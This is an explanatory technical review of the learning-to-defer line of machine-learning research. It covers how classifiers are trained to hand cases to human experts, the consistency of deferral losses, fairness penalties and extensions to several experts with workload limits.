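# How Madras, Pitassi and Zemel's Learning to Defer Shaped Research on Human-AI Collaboration

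## The original proposal: a model that takes the next decision-maker into account

Learning to defer is a way to train a machine-learning model to share decisions with an expert, usually a human. For each case, the system either outputs the model's prediction or passes the case to the expert to decide. Training aims for high system accuracy, the share of all cases decided correctly, whether by the model or the expert. The usual examples are high-stakes decisions where a professional is available, such as diagnoses and bail rulings.

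The name "learning to defer" comes from three computer scientists at the University of Toronto: David Madras, then a PhD student, and the professors Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel. In November 2017, *Predict Responsibly* presented the idea mainly as a way to make automated decisions fairer (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017). The version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2018 added accuracy to the subtitle alongside fairness, and described the method as a generalisation of an older one, rejection learning (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018).

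### Rejection learning and its fixed price

In rejection learning, a model may decline to predict, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. C. K. Chow worked out the best possible rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the penalty is 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one, and c for declining, the model should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than c. For a yes-or-no label, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule as two cut-offs. The model predicts "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, predicts "no" if it is below c, and declines in between. When c = 0.2, the model predicts only if it is more than 80% sure.

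Chow's rule assumes that the true probabilities are known, which they never are in practice. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection* (2016), therefore trained two functions together: a classifier, which predicts the label, and a rejector, which picks the cases to decline. They showed that simply declining cases where the classifier's score is close to its decision boundary can fail when the classifier comes from a limited family, such as straight lines, because the region worth rejecting may not lie around that boundary. Their definition lets the cost c(x) vary from case to case, though they then take it as constant "for simplicity".

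Cortes and colleagues give extra medical tests and routing a phone call to a customer representative as examples of the cost of rejection. In both examples, somebody still has to settle the case, and a constant cost c amounts to assuming that they do equally well on every case. The usual ways of scoring these systems also ignored how well the next decision-maker does. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes a trade-off between accuracy on the cases the classifier keeps and coverage, the share of cases it keeps. Neither number depends on what happens to the rejected cases. Even the survey's "combined" measure counts a rejection as a success if the classifier would have been wrong, whatever the next decision-maker does with the case.

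Madras and colleagues illustrate the point with melanoma. A model that is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma might pass suspected cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the patient would have been better off with the model's prediction, despite its uncertainty. For an illness the doctor knows well, the system should pass on cases more readily than the model's uncertainty alone would suggest.

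Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Take three groups of patients, all the same size:

| Group | Model is right | Doctor is right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 85% |
| Second | 65% | 55% |
| Third | 70% | 95% |

The model alone gets 75.0% of all cases right and the doctor alone 78.3%. The model is weakest on the second group, but passing that group to the doctor lowers system accuracy to 71.7%, below what either achieves alone. Passing the third group instead raises it to 83.3%.

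If the model's confidence matches its accuracy, tuning the cost c can't make it pass the third group to the doctor while keeping the second, because it would have to pass cases at 70% confidence and keep cases at 65%. With c between 0.30 and 0.35, the model passes only the second group. With c between 0.10 and 0.30, it passes the second and third, for an overall accuracy of 80.0%. Below 0.10 it passes every case, and above 0.35 it passes none. Accuracy on the kept cases doesn't identify the better choice either, since it is 80.0% when the model passes only the second group and 77.5% when it passes only the third, which is the better choice.

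### The two-stage system

In the 2018 setup, the model sees inputs X and predicts a label Y, which is 0 or 1. The expert sees X and extra information Z that the model never gets. If the pass variable s is 0, the model's prediction stands, and if s is 1, the case goes to the expert, whose answer becomes the system's answer.

In *Predict responsibly*, a University of Toronto news interview from May 2018, Madras explained in plain terms what Z, the information only the human has, could be. A person may have qualitative information that nobody could put into the data, or know about "something happening in the real world that didn't get inputted into the algorithm". In medicine, Madras said, the output could show that a prediction is uncertain, and a doctor should then decide on the treatment.

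The proposal assumes that the expert is fixed, so training changes the model and the pass decisions but not the person. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) keeps this assumption in its formal statement of the problem and calls the human a "possibly inconsistent black box". The proposal also assumes that nobody reviews the model's decisions on the cases it keeps. In decision support, by contrast, a person sees the model's advice and then makes every decision. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between learning to defer and its own design, in which the human always decides and the algorithm only controls when the human sees extra information.

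Write ℓ for the loss on a single case, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the truth. The system loss adds up, over all training cases,

(1 − s) · ℓ(Y, model's prediction) + s · ℓ(Y, expert's prediction)

so each case contributes the loss of whoever decided it. Rejection learning has the same first term, but its second term is just s · c, the fixed price. An optional extra charge for passing can go into the deferral loss as well, to reflect that an expert's time isn't free.

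The paper's theorem follows almost immediately from comparing the two losses. Suppose the expert's loss is the same number α on every case. The second term is then s times the sum of α and any extra charge, which is rejection learning with c equal to that sum. Rejection learning is therefore the special case of learning to defer in which the next decision-maker is equally good on every case, such as an infallible expert with α = 0. In the clinic above, Chow's rule with c = 0.2 would be correct if the doctor were right on 80% of the cases in every group.

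One of the NeurIPS reviewers found the statement of the theorem confusing because the proof relied on the extra penalty, which isn't in the original deferral loss. The reviewer would have preferred the direct version, c = α, but agreed that the one-to-one correspondence holds. The theorem is useful for showing what was missing, though it is not a deep result. One could reach the same formulation from Cortes and colleagues' work by letting c(x) vary again and setting it to the expert's expected loss on case x. The new part is that c(x) comes from data on the expert's actual decisions.

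### Two ways to train it

Madras and colleagues offer two training methods. The simpler one starts from an ordinary classifier that outputs a score between 0 and 1. After training, the developer picks two thresholds that make the system loss small. Scores below the lower threshold become "no", scores above the upper one become "yes", and anything in between goes to the expert. This method also works on an existing model.

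The thresholds depend only on the score, so two patients with the same score are handled the same way, even if the expert is excellent on one patient's subgroup and little better than guessing on the other's. In the clinic example, if the model leans towards the same answer in the second and third groups, any band of scores wide enough to include the third group at 70% also includes the second at 65%. The appendix to the 2018 paper fits separate thresholds for each sensitive group, such as one pair for each race, but this helps only if the expert's weakness is related to the sensitive attribute.

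The second method trains the predictor and the rejector together. A neural network outputs a prediction and a probability of passing, which can depend on the inputs X as well as on the prediction. The rejector can therefore learn that the expert is weak on a certain kind of case, because the loss goes up whenever such a case is passed. During training, s is drawn at random for each case according to the passing probability. Gradient descent can't differentiate through a random draw, so Madras and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation called the Concrete relaxation. After training, the system stops sampling and passes a case if the probability is above one half.

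Joint training has another advantage, which Hendrickx and colleagues describe for rejection in general. A classifier trained first, on all the data, is partly fitted to cases it will later hand over. If it is trained together with the rejector, it can specialize in the cases it keeps. In their 2018 paper, however, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel also suggest blocking the rejector's gradient from flowing back into the classifier, so that the classifier remains a decent predictor on its own.

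The loss, averaged over the coin flips, is the classifier's loss times the probability of keeping the case plus the expert's loss times the probability of passing it on. Later researchers replaced this mixture-of-experts loss because it isn't consistent, meaning that minimising it isn't guaranteed to produce the best decision rule, even with unlimited data.

### The fairness penalty

The fairness part builds on equalized odds, a standard criterion. In the slides for a talk, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Madras defines it as the prediction being independent of the sensitive attribute given the true label. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that both groups should have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, for instance, Black and white defendants should be equally likely to be wrongly labeled "high risk".

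A model rarely satisfies this exactly, so Madras and colleagues add the size of the gaps to the loss, multiplied by a weight that sets how much accuracy to give up to shrink them. They compute the gaps from predicted probabilities rather than error counts, which keeps the penalty smooth enough for gradient descent.

The penalty covers the decisions of the whole system, including the expert's. If the expert is biased against one group, sending that group's cases to the expert tends to widen the gap between groups, so training pushes those cases back to the classifier. A penalty on the classifier's own predictions could not do this, because a fair classifier can still defer uncertain cases to a biased expert.

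### Experiments with simulated experts

Madras and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets. COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica released, contains records of criminal defendants in Florida, split into 7,718 training cases and 3,309 test cases. The task is to predict who will reoffend, with race as the sensitive attribute. Heritage Health contains insurance records, split into 46,769 training cases and 20,044 test cases. The task is to predict whether a patient's Charlson Index, a score for other serious illnesses, is above zero, with age as the sensitive attribute. One reviewer asked why age was treated as sensitive, since it is a strong and arguably fair predictor of illness.

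The experts in the experiments were classifiers rather than people, trained on the same inputs as the model plus one extra piece of information. On Heritage Health, this was the patient's main diagnosis group, and the simulated expert was wrong on 16% of cases, compared with 21% for the baseline model. On COMPAS, the expert was wrong on 24% of cases and the model on 29%, but the extra information was whether the defendant went on to reoffend violently. No judge could know that at a bail hearing, and for defendants who did, it reveals the outcome being predicted. The COMPAS expert is better thought of as a predictor that is right about a certain subset of cases than as a stand-in for a judge.

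The researchers built three kinds of expert from this starting point. The first is accurate and ignores fairness. The second is heavily biased because they reversed the fairness penalty in its training to reward unfairness. The third has the extra information but is unreliable on one subgroup.

With the accurate and the biased expert, the deferring model generally achieved better combinations of accuracy and fairness than a rejection-learning model. The result with the inconsistent expert was more informative because it showed whether the rejector had learned what it should. The rejection-learning model passed cases to the expert at similar rates from the subgroups on which the expert was reliable and unreliable, because it had no information about the expert. The deferring model passed more cases from the reliable subgroup. One reviewer said the paper should emphasise this finding.

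Madras, Pitassi and Zemel also looked at minimum subgroup accuracy, the accuracy on whichever subgroup does worst. For a given minimum, the deferring models had higher overall accuracy. Another reviewer pointed out that this widens the gap between groups. If the worst-off group stays at 70% and the average rises, the other groups must have improved. Whether that is less fair depends on whether one cares about the gap or about the worst-off group's accuracy, and the paper's own criterion, equalized odds, is about gaps.

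### What the reviewers made of it

The three reviewers whose reviews NeurIPS (2018) published with *Predict Responsibly* agreed that the idea was good but differed on how much the paper had shown. The first was content with simulated experts, and thought that real people would have improved the experiments but brought many new difficulties, and weren't needed to show the merits of the approach. (Madras had said in the University of Toronto interview that the model had no specific application yet.) The second asked for comparisons with other methods that trade accuracy against equalized odds. After the authors replied, this reviewer accepted that the comparisons might be hard to set up, but still rated the paper only marginally above the acceptance threshold.

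The third reviewer, who liked the approach but at first leaned towards rejecting the paper, raised the objection that stayed relevant the longest. Training the system requires both the true labels and the expert's decisions for the same cases, and the reviewer struggled to think of situations where enough of both would exist. Experts also differ, so a rejector trained on one doctor's decisions may be wrong for another doctor, which would mean collecting the data again.

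A reviewer called the comparison with rejection learning "not quite fair" because the deferring model gets the expert's answer on every training case, while a rejection-learning model needs only a fixed penalty for rejecting. With that extra information, the deferring model should do better. The reviewer wanted to see how much expert data the gain requires, rather than a demonstration that the gain exists. This objection seems right, and the 2018 experiments don't address it, because a simulated expert can label fifty thousand cases without human effort.

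The authors replied with two scenarios that the reviewer found practical, and the reviewer raised the score to 6. The first was detecting trends shared by decision-makers. If most radiologists miss the same kind of tumour, a rejector trained on their pooled decisions should be somewhat useful with a radiologist it has no data on. The second was crowdsourcing, where many people label the same items and their individual answers are already recorded. Neither scenario covers a single specialist with a few hundred recorded decisions, a case that later proposals such as *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) try to address.

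Labels can be unreliable even where they exist. Zemel told the University of Toronto interviewer that training has to rely on historical decisions, whose outcomes "can be themselves biased or in a sense incomplete". The system loss treats Y as the truth, so if past decision-makers' bias affected the recorded values of Y, an expert who shares that bias will look accurate, and the rejector will learn to pass that expert more cases.

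## Training the deferral rule: why the 2018 loss was replaced

The 2018 loss isn't consistent, even with reliable labels and plenty of expert decisions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed why in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* and proposed the loss that most later work starts from.

To make as few errors as possible, the classifier should pick the most probable label, and the system should defer if the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as that label's probability. Suppose a patient has one of three illnesses, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 given the model's inputs. The classifier's best guess is right half the time, so an expert who correctly diagnoses 60% of such patients should get the case.

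The system has to learn all this from data, but gradient descent can't minimise the number of errors directly, because a tiny change to the model usually leaves that number unchanged. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth surrogate loss, which they want to be consistent. Cortes and colleagues already had consistent losses for rejection learning with yes-or-no labels. But in 2019, Ni and colleagues showed that the same construction can't be consistent when there are more than two labels.

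### Deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more class. A network for K labels gets K + 1 outputs, and the softmax function turns these into positive scores that add up to 1. The loss on a training case is

−log(score of the true label) − [expert is right] · log(score of deferral)

where the bracket is 1 if the expert's recorded answer was right and 0 otherwise. The first term is the cross-entropy loss that ordinary classifiers use. The second term favours a high deferral score, but only on cases that the expert got right. After training, the system defers when deferral has the highest score.

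For the patient above, the loss averaged over many similar patients is

−0.5 log p₁ − 0.3 log p₂ − 0.2 log p₃ − 0.6 log p(defer)

This sum is smallest when the scores, which must add up to 1, are proportional to the weights in front of the logs. The weights add up to 1.6, so the best scores are 0.3125, 0.1875 and 0.125 for the three illnesses and 0.375 for deferral. Deferral correctly gets the highest score. If the expert were right only 40% of the time, the first illness would score highest, with 0.357 against 0.286 for deferral. The loss is consistent because dividing all the probabilities by the same number doesn't change their order.

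### The flaw in the mixture-of-experts loss

To compare their loss with the 2018 one, Mozannar and Sontag first had to extend the older loss to more than two labels. Their version is

P(keep) · (−log(score of the true label)) + P(defer) · [expert is wrong]

In the 2018 loss, the classifier's part is a log loss and the expert's part is an error count, so the two aren't in the same units. If a case has two possible labels, one of them 70% likely, the classifier's best output is 0.7 and 0.3, which gives an average log loss of 0.61, although its error rate is only 0.3. An expert who is wrong 40% of the time contributes 0.4. Because 0.4 is lower than 0.61, the system defers, which raises its error rate on such cases from 0.3 to 0.4, and more data won't fix this.

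The original loss in *Predict Responsibly* doesn't mix units in this way, because the labels are binary and the expert supplies a probability, which gets the same log loss as the model's. Minimising that loss gives the lowest possible log loss for the whole system, but not necessarily the fewest errors. For example, an expert who is right 80% of the time but always claims to be 99% sure has an average log loss of 0.93. The system would not defer the 70% case to this expert, even though the expert is more accurate. So the original loss isn't consistent for system accuracy either, but here the cause is badly calibrated experts.

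### Experiments against the older methods

Mozannar and Sontag tested their own implementation of the 2018 approach on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Their simulated expert was perfect on the first k classes and guessed at random on the rest. The expert gave answers without probabilities, so they set its loss to nearly zero when it was right and to log 10, about 2.3, when it was wrong. The baseline therefore differed from both the original binary loss and the version in their proof.

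For k from 1 to 7, this baseline almost never deferred, and system accuracy stayed at 90.40%, while the 2020 loss reached 93.4% at k = 5. At k = 8 and 9, the baseline also ended training without deferring. Baseline models saved about halfway through training did defer, and their accuracy was 94.48% and 95.09%, compared with 97.30% and 97.70% for the 2020 loss. Both methods reached 100% at k = 10, when the expert was perfect on all ten classes.

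The baseline stopped deferring because the network memorised the training images. Its loss on them fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed the same, so the classifier looked better than the expert on almost every image. This looks more like overfitting than the failure of consistency that Mozannar and Sontag describe, and their proof concerns a system that defers too often, whereas this one stopped deferring. One remedy they suggest, training the classifier and the rejector on different data, would leave the loss unchanged. The 2020 loss is less prone to the problem because, on a case that the expert got right, it is lowest when the true label and deferral each score one half, so memorising the case doesn't push the deferral score to zero.

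The stronger competitor was a method that Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2019. It trains a classifier without regard to the expert, trains a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and gives each case to the classifier or the expert, whichever has the higher estimated chance of being right. This method is also consistent, but its classifier can't adapt to the expert. Suppose the expert is perfect on a large group of cases that no straight line can separate, while a line would do well on the remaining small group. A linear classifier trained on all the cases may fit neither group, even though it only needs to fit the small one.

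Mozannar and Sontag simulated this situation 200 times with linear models. A variant of their loss that drops the classifier's term on every case the expert got right beat confidence comparison by 6.39 percentage points on average (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06) and their version of the 2018 method by 2.01 points (0.14 to 4.06). However, this variant isn't consistent. The consistent loss only matched confidence comparison, which puts it roughly 4 points behind the 2018 method.

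On CIFAR-10, the 2020 loss had its largest advantage over confidence comparison when training data was scarce. With 2,000 training images and k = 5, it reached 70.12% accuracy, while confidence comparison reached 62.33%. The system trained with the 2020 loss relied much more on the expert, keeping 36% of cases while confidence comparison kept 73%. With all 50,000 images, the accuracy gap was about one percentage point.

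Another test used CIFAR10H, which has about fifty crowdworkers' labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. The simulated expert drew its answers from these labels and was right 95.22% of the time. Training with the 2020 loss gave 96.29% accuracy, using expert answers for only 5,000 images and estimates of the expert's errors for the rest. Confidence comparison gave 95.09%, no better than the expert alone.

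### Does the 2018 classifier adapt to the expert?

Mozannar and Sontag also object that the 2018 approach doesn't let the model adapt to the expert. By contrast, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) write in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that the classifier in this approach specialises in the cases it keeps and disregards the rest.

The equations in *Predict Responsibly* support Leitão and colleagues. They weight the classifier's loss on each case by the probability that the system keeps the case, so a case with a 90% chance of deferral has a tenth of the influence on the classifier that it would have with no chance of deferral. The expert's record affects what the classifier learns because it affects these probabilities.

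The disagreement probably comes from the optional step of blocking the rejector's gradient. The deferral probability depends partly on the classifier's prediction, so training can change the prediction to change who decides. Blocking the gradient prevents this but leaves the weighting in place. Mozannar and Sontag went further in their implementation and trained the classifier with ordinary cross-entropy, as if there were no expert. They had found that the released code differed from the paper in places, so they may have been following the code. Their objection does apply to the 2018 threshold method, which starts from an already trained classifier.

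Leitão and colleagues illustrate the drawbacks of specialising with fraud detection, where analysts often look at the model's score before they decide. A classifier that has specialised in the cases it keeps can't give analysts a useful score on the deferred ones, and it can't take over if the analysts are unavailable.

Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 loss allows less specialisation than the 2018 equations because the classifier's term keeps its full weight on every case, including those the system will defer. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues made this criticism in *Who Should Predict?* (2023). The 2020 loss has an adjustable weight that shrinks the term when the expert is right, but any value other than 1 makes the loss inconsistent.

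Adapting the classifier to the expert matters most for small models. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) compared joint training with training the classifier first and the rejector second. If the classifier family has VC dimension d, a standard measure of flexibility, then for some combination of data and expert, the two-step method's error rate is at least 1/(d + 1) higher. For a linear classifier with nine inputs, d is 10 and the worst-case gap is at least 9 percentage points. The guaranteed gap shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible.

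### Calibration and underfitting

The 2020 loss also had problems. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) examined whether its scores give a usable estimate of the expert's accuracy. At the optimum, that accuracy equals the deferral score divided by one minus the deferral score. In the example with three illnesses, this gives 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. A perfect expert corresponds to a deferral score of 0.5, but the softmax allows higher scores, which imply that the expert is right more than 100% of the time.

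In a CIFAR-10 test with an expert who was right 75% of the time on half the classes and 20% of the time on the others, the estimated probability that the expert was correct was above 1 for 39.4% of test images. Even after Verma and Nalisnick capped these values at 1, the estimates were off from the expert's true accuracy by an average of 7.58 percentage points.

Their alternative replaces the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each label and one for whether the expert will be right. The estimated probability that the expert will be right is now always between 0 and 1, and the average calibration error fell to 3.01 points. This one-vs-all loss is also consistent, and its accuracy was comparable or better. However, its label probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. The flaw in the 2020 loss matters to anyone who reads the deferral score as a risk estimate, but it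 needn't affect who decides a case, since deferral can still have the highest score when it should.

The other problem is underfitting, which can occur when deferral carries an extra penalty, for instance for the expert's time. The general form of the 2020 loss gives each possible action a weight equal to the worst action's penalty minus its own. Suppose there are 100 labels, deferring adds a penalty of 0.1, and the expert is wrong on a case. Deferral then has a penalty of 1.1, the highest of any action. The true label has no penalty, so its weight is 1.1. Each of the 99 wrong labels has a penalty of 1 and so a weight of 0.1, for a total of 9.9. Training therefore pulls the true label's score towards 10%. That is still the highest score, so the loss remains consistent, but the classifier has only a weak signal to learn from.

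In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) credit Narasimhan and colleagues (2022) with identifying classifier underfitting in the single-expert setting and proposing a correction applied after training. They credit Liu and colleagues (2024) with a remedy applied during training.

### What consistency leaves out

Consistency assumes that the model can represent any function. With a restricted family, such as linear models, minimizing a consistent loss can miss a perfect solution. Mozannar and colleagues studied cases where a linear classifier and a linear rejector exist that together make no errors. Linear programming can efficiently find a perfect linear classifier on its own. But they proved that no efficient algorithm for finding the pair can guarantee an error rate even slightly below one half, which is the error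 rate of coin-flipping for a yes-or-no label. This result holds unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, and most computer scientists believe they are different.

The proof turns a known hard problem into a deferral problem. In this deferral problem, the label is "yes" only for points on the correct side of two lines, and the expert always answers "no". The system can defer everything on the wrong side of the second line, where "no" is always right, and use the first line to classify the rest. An efficient algorithm for finding this classifier and rejector would also find the two lines, which earlier work had shown to be hard.

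Moderately sized problems can still be solved exactly, even though the task is hard in the worst case. Mozannar and colleagues wrote it as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. For each training case, one of these unknowns records whether the system defers and another records whether the classifier is wrong. A commercial solver can then minimise the number of training errors directly, without a surrogate loss. On noisy synthetic data with 1,000 cases, where the lowest achievable error was 7.5%, this method had an error of 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the 2020 loss.

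For larger problems they proposed a new surrogate loss, which had an error of 17.8% on the same data:

−2 log(score of the true label + [expert is right] · score of deferral)

If the expert is right, the new loss lets the system put its score on the true label, on deferral or on any mixture of the two. With 0.99 on deferral and 0.01 on the true label, the new loss is zero. The 2020 loss would be 4.6, mostly because it penalizes the classifier for not learning a case that the expert was going to decide.

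The 2018 type of loss shares this strength. If a perfect pair exists in a family such as linear models or common neural networks, scaling up its scores brings the loss as close to zero as one likes, because every case goes to someone who gets it right. Mozannar and Sontag had proved this in 2020, alongside the inconsistency result, and their own loss lacks the property. Minimising the 2018 type of loss therefore finds a perfect pair when there is one, although gradient descent may get stuck on the way. The 2023 benchmark shows both sides of this (system accuracy, in per cent):

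| Training method | Synthetic data, perfect linear pair exists | Synthetic data, no perfect pair | CIFAR-10, expert perfect on five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 type of loss | 99.2 | 77.4 | 55.0 |
| Confidence comparison | 91.8 | 83.6 | 62.1 |
| 2020 loss | 89.1 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| One-vs-all loss | 91.8 | 83.9 | 78.6 |
| 2023 surrogate | 97.9 | 87.9 | 79.5 |

Mozannar and colleagues write that only their two methods came near zero error in an experiment on data where a classifier and deferral rule can be paired to make no errors. This seems inconsistent with their own results, which show the older loss reaching 99.2% accuracy. But the older loss did badly elsewhere, and few real datasets allow a perfect pair.

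The benchmark also weakens the case for elaborate losses in general. On CIFAR10H, in a different set-up from the 2020 test, confidence comparison reached 96.8% and the 2020 loss reached 96.0%. On three of four versions of a noisy photo dataset, deferring when the classifier's confidence was low gave the best result, without any model of the human. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying confidence comparison first.

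### The theory since 2023

It was unclear in 2023 whether one loss could be consistent and also find a perfect pair within a restricted family. According to Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), their 2024 work settled this with a family of losses that do both. For a given model family, these losses also have bounds on how far the deferral error can be from its best value when the surrogate loss is close to its own best value. The 2025 paper extends such guarantees to several experts.

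Mao and colleagues and Montreuil and colleagues both treat Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 formulation as the standard setting. Mao and colleagues begin their history of deferral losses with it. Montreuil and colleagues call its extra-class approach "dominant", though they still credit the 2018 paper with introducing the problem.

Montreuil and colleagues still want to drop the extra class. They argue that consistency determines the decision at the optimum but not how training gets there, and that labels and experts shouldn't compete for one total score. In their network, one output layer estimates the label probabilities and another estimates each expert's chance of being right. For the patient with three illnesses, the ideal outputs would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from the first layer and 0.6 from the second, with no conversion needed. When the two parts share no layers, the method is close to the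 confidence comparison that Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2019, and the classifier again learns its task without specialising around the expert.

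## Several experts, limited time and missing data

Even with better losses, the 2018 system assumes one expert who is always available and whose decision the developer knows for every training case. The NeurIPS reviewers already doubted that such data would exist. In 2022, Leitão and colleagues examined these assumptions using an example from online shopping, where software decides on most of the thousands of daily purchases and human fraud analysts review only the hardest, perhaps 5%.

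### Where fraud detection breaks the assumptions

The company in this example has no human decisions for the other 95% of purchases. Mozannar and Sontag suggested predicting the missing decisions from the recorded ones, but analysts review the purchases that the classifier is unsure about, and their decisions on those don't reliably predict how they would handle easy ones. The company therefore can't use its logs to upgrade a confidence-based system to learning to defer. It also can't retrain a learning-to-defer system on that system's own logs, because the cases the system decided itself have no human decision. Retraining matters because fraudsters change tactics in response to detection, and analysts' habits change too.

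A team of analysts makes the data problem worse. If all n members have to review every deferred purchase to provide training data, the team gets through only 1/n as many purchases. And if one analyst is better than everyone else on every kind of purchase, a system that considers one case at a time will overload that analyst by sending them everything. It would be better to save them for cases that their colleagues would probably get wrong.

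Leitão and colleagues suggest training the classifier on all cases first, then learning only how to assign cases, because a specialised classifier can't advise analysts on deferred cases or fill in when analysts are absent. This gives up the benefits of specialisation, which can be large for small models, but that seems reasonable for a team whose staffing changes from day to day.

Outcomes, like human decisions, can be missing from the data. If the shop declines a purchase, it never learns whether the purchase was fraudulent. A court can see whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge grants bail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The system loss scores both the classifier and the expert against the true label, so it can't use these cases.

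Leitão and colleagues describe an alternative from Gao and colleagues (2021) that replaces labels with rewards. A declined purchase earns zero whether or not it was fraudulent, an accepted legitimate purchase earns revenue, and an accepted fraudulent one loses money. This removes the need for true labels, but training still requires a human decision on every case. Another option is to take decision-makers who decline the same share of purchases and compare how many frauds they let through, since those frauds are later discovered.

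### Choosing whom to ask

Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi extended learning to defer to teams in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021). They modeled each expert separately, because experts differ in skill and bias, and kept the 2018 paper's concern with fairness. In *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* (2022), Hemmer and colleagues used a mixture-of-experts method to optimize the performance of the team as a whole. A loss function for a team gives each expert a separate probability of deciding the case.

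This method isn't consistent either, as Verma and colleagues showed in 2023. They replaced it with team versions of the 2020 loss and the one-vs-all loss, according to Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*. For K labels and J experts, the network has K + J outputs. The softmax version of the loss is

−log(score of the true label) − Σⱼ [expert j is right] · log(score of deferring to expert j)

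so every expert who got the training case right adds a term. After training, the system chooses the option with the highest score, which is either a label or a particular expert.

These losses allow more than one expert, but Verma and colleagues still assume that the training data contain every expert's decision on every case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that the one-vs-all version doesn't need all of these decisions, because each expert's yes-or-no classifier can train on only the cases that expert decided.

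### How adding experts can harm the classifier

Liu and colleagues found that adding an expert can make a trained system worse, even though the best possible system never gets worse, because it can ignore the new expert. The earlier patient's two most likely illnesses have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. With one expert who is right 60% of the time, the gap between their ideal scores was 0.125. With three such experts, the weights in the loss add up to 2.8 instead of 1.6, so the scores are 0.179 and 0.107, and the gap is only 0.071. The loss is still consistent because the order of the labels is the same, but a classifier with limited training data can more easily confuse the two illnesses.

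With a single expert, underfitting had appeared only when deferral carried an extra penalty, but with several experts it appears even without that penalty. The earlier remedies don't help, including one that several of the same researchers proposed in 2024.

Their new remedy is PiCCE, short for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert". For each training case, it picks the expert with the highest current deferral score among those who were right, and adds a term to the loss for that expert alone. If no expert was right, only the classifier's term remains. Simply picking the highest-scoring expert, right or wrong, would make the loss jump whenever the pick switched between an expert who was right and one who was wrong, which would make gradient descent unreliable.

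With PiCCE, the weights add up to 1 plus the chance that at least one expert is right, so their total can't exceed 2. If the three experts in the example make mistakes independently, that chance is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 and the gap between the two illnesses is 0.103. Adding more experts can't bring the gap below 0.1.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with simulated "dog experts". Each expert was right 85% of the time on five dog breeds of its own and 75% of the time on other breeds, and guessed on everything else. System error, in per cent, was:

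| Number of experts | Softmax loss | Softmax with PiCCE | One-vs-all loss | One-vs-all with PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.74 | 42.10 | 45.77 | 42.41 |
| 12 | 46.36 | 41.50 | 57.66 | 42.45 |
| 20 | 48.00 | 41.32 | 66.56 | 42.25 |

With the softmax loss, the system deferred 11 to 12% of images throughout, so most of the extra errors probably came from a weaker classifier. The one-vs-all loss did even worse, and a shrinking gap can't be the cause, because its ideal label scores are the true probabilities however many experts there are. Perhaps the shared network learns the label task less well as the number of expert terms grows.

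On MiceBone, a dataset labeled by human annotators, going from two to eight experts raised the error from 15.17% to 16.72% with the softmax loss but lowered it from 15.23% to 13.35% with PiCCE. PiCCE still needs every expert's decision on every training case to determine who was right.

Montreuil and colleagues object that PiCCE lowers the scores of all the other experts who were right, so an expert who starts slightly ahead keeps being chosen and a specialist who is rarely needed may never get a high score. In their simulation with one such specialist, they looked at cases that the specialist and other experts all got right. PiCCE never chose the specialist in these cases, while their own method, which has separate outputs for labels and experts, chose the specialist with probability 0.994.

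They also tested CIFAR-10 with 32 simulated experts whose skills largely overlapped. System accuracy was 71.2% with the softmax loss, 85.9% with PiCCE and 91.9% with separate outputs. The classifier alone reached 90.8%, so PiCCE's system was less accurate in this test than using no experts. The choice of method mattered much less with labels from real annotators. With 20 annotations per image, separate outputs reached 96.2%, and PiCCE and the softmax loss both reached 95.6%.

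### Sharing out a limited workload

Alves, Leitão and colleagues dealt with workload by separating prediction from assignment. They train a classifier on its own, and a second model to predict whether a given expert would be right about a given case. The second model learns from all the experts' records together and needs only one expert decision per case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's work. It looks for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions, given how many of the cases each expert can take.

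Assigning cases together instead of one at a time can make a large difference to accuracy. Suppose two analysts can each take one case. Analyst A has a 0.95 probability of being right on the first case and 0.90 on the second, while analyst B has 0.90 on the first and 0.60 on the second. Sending the first case to A, the better analyst, leaves B with the second, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Giving the first case to B and the second to A raises this to 1.80.

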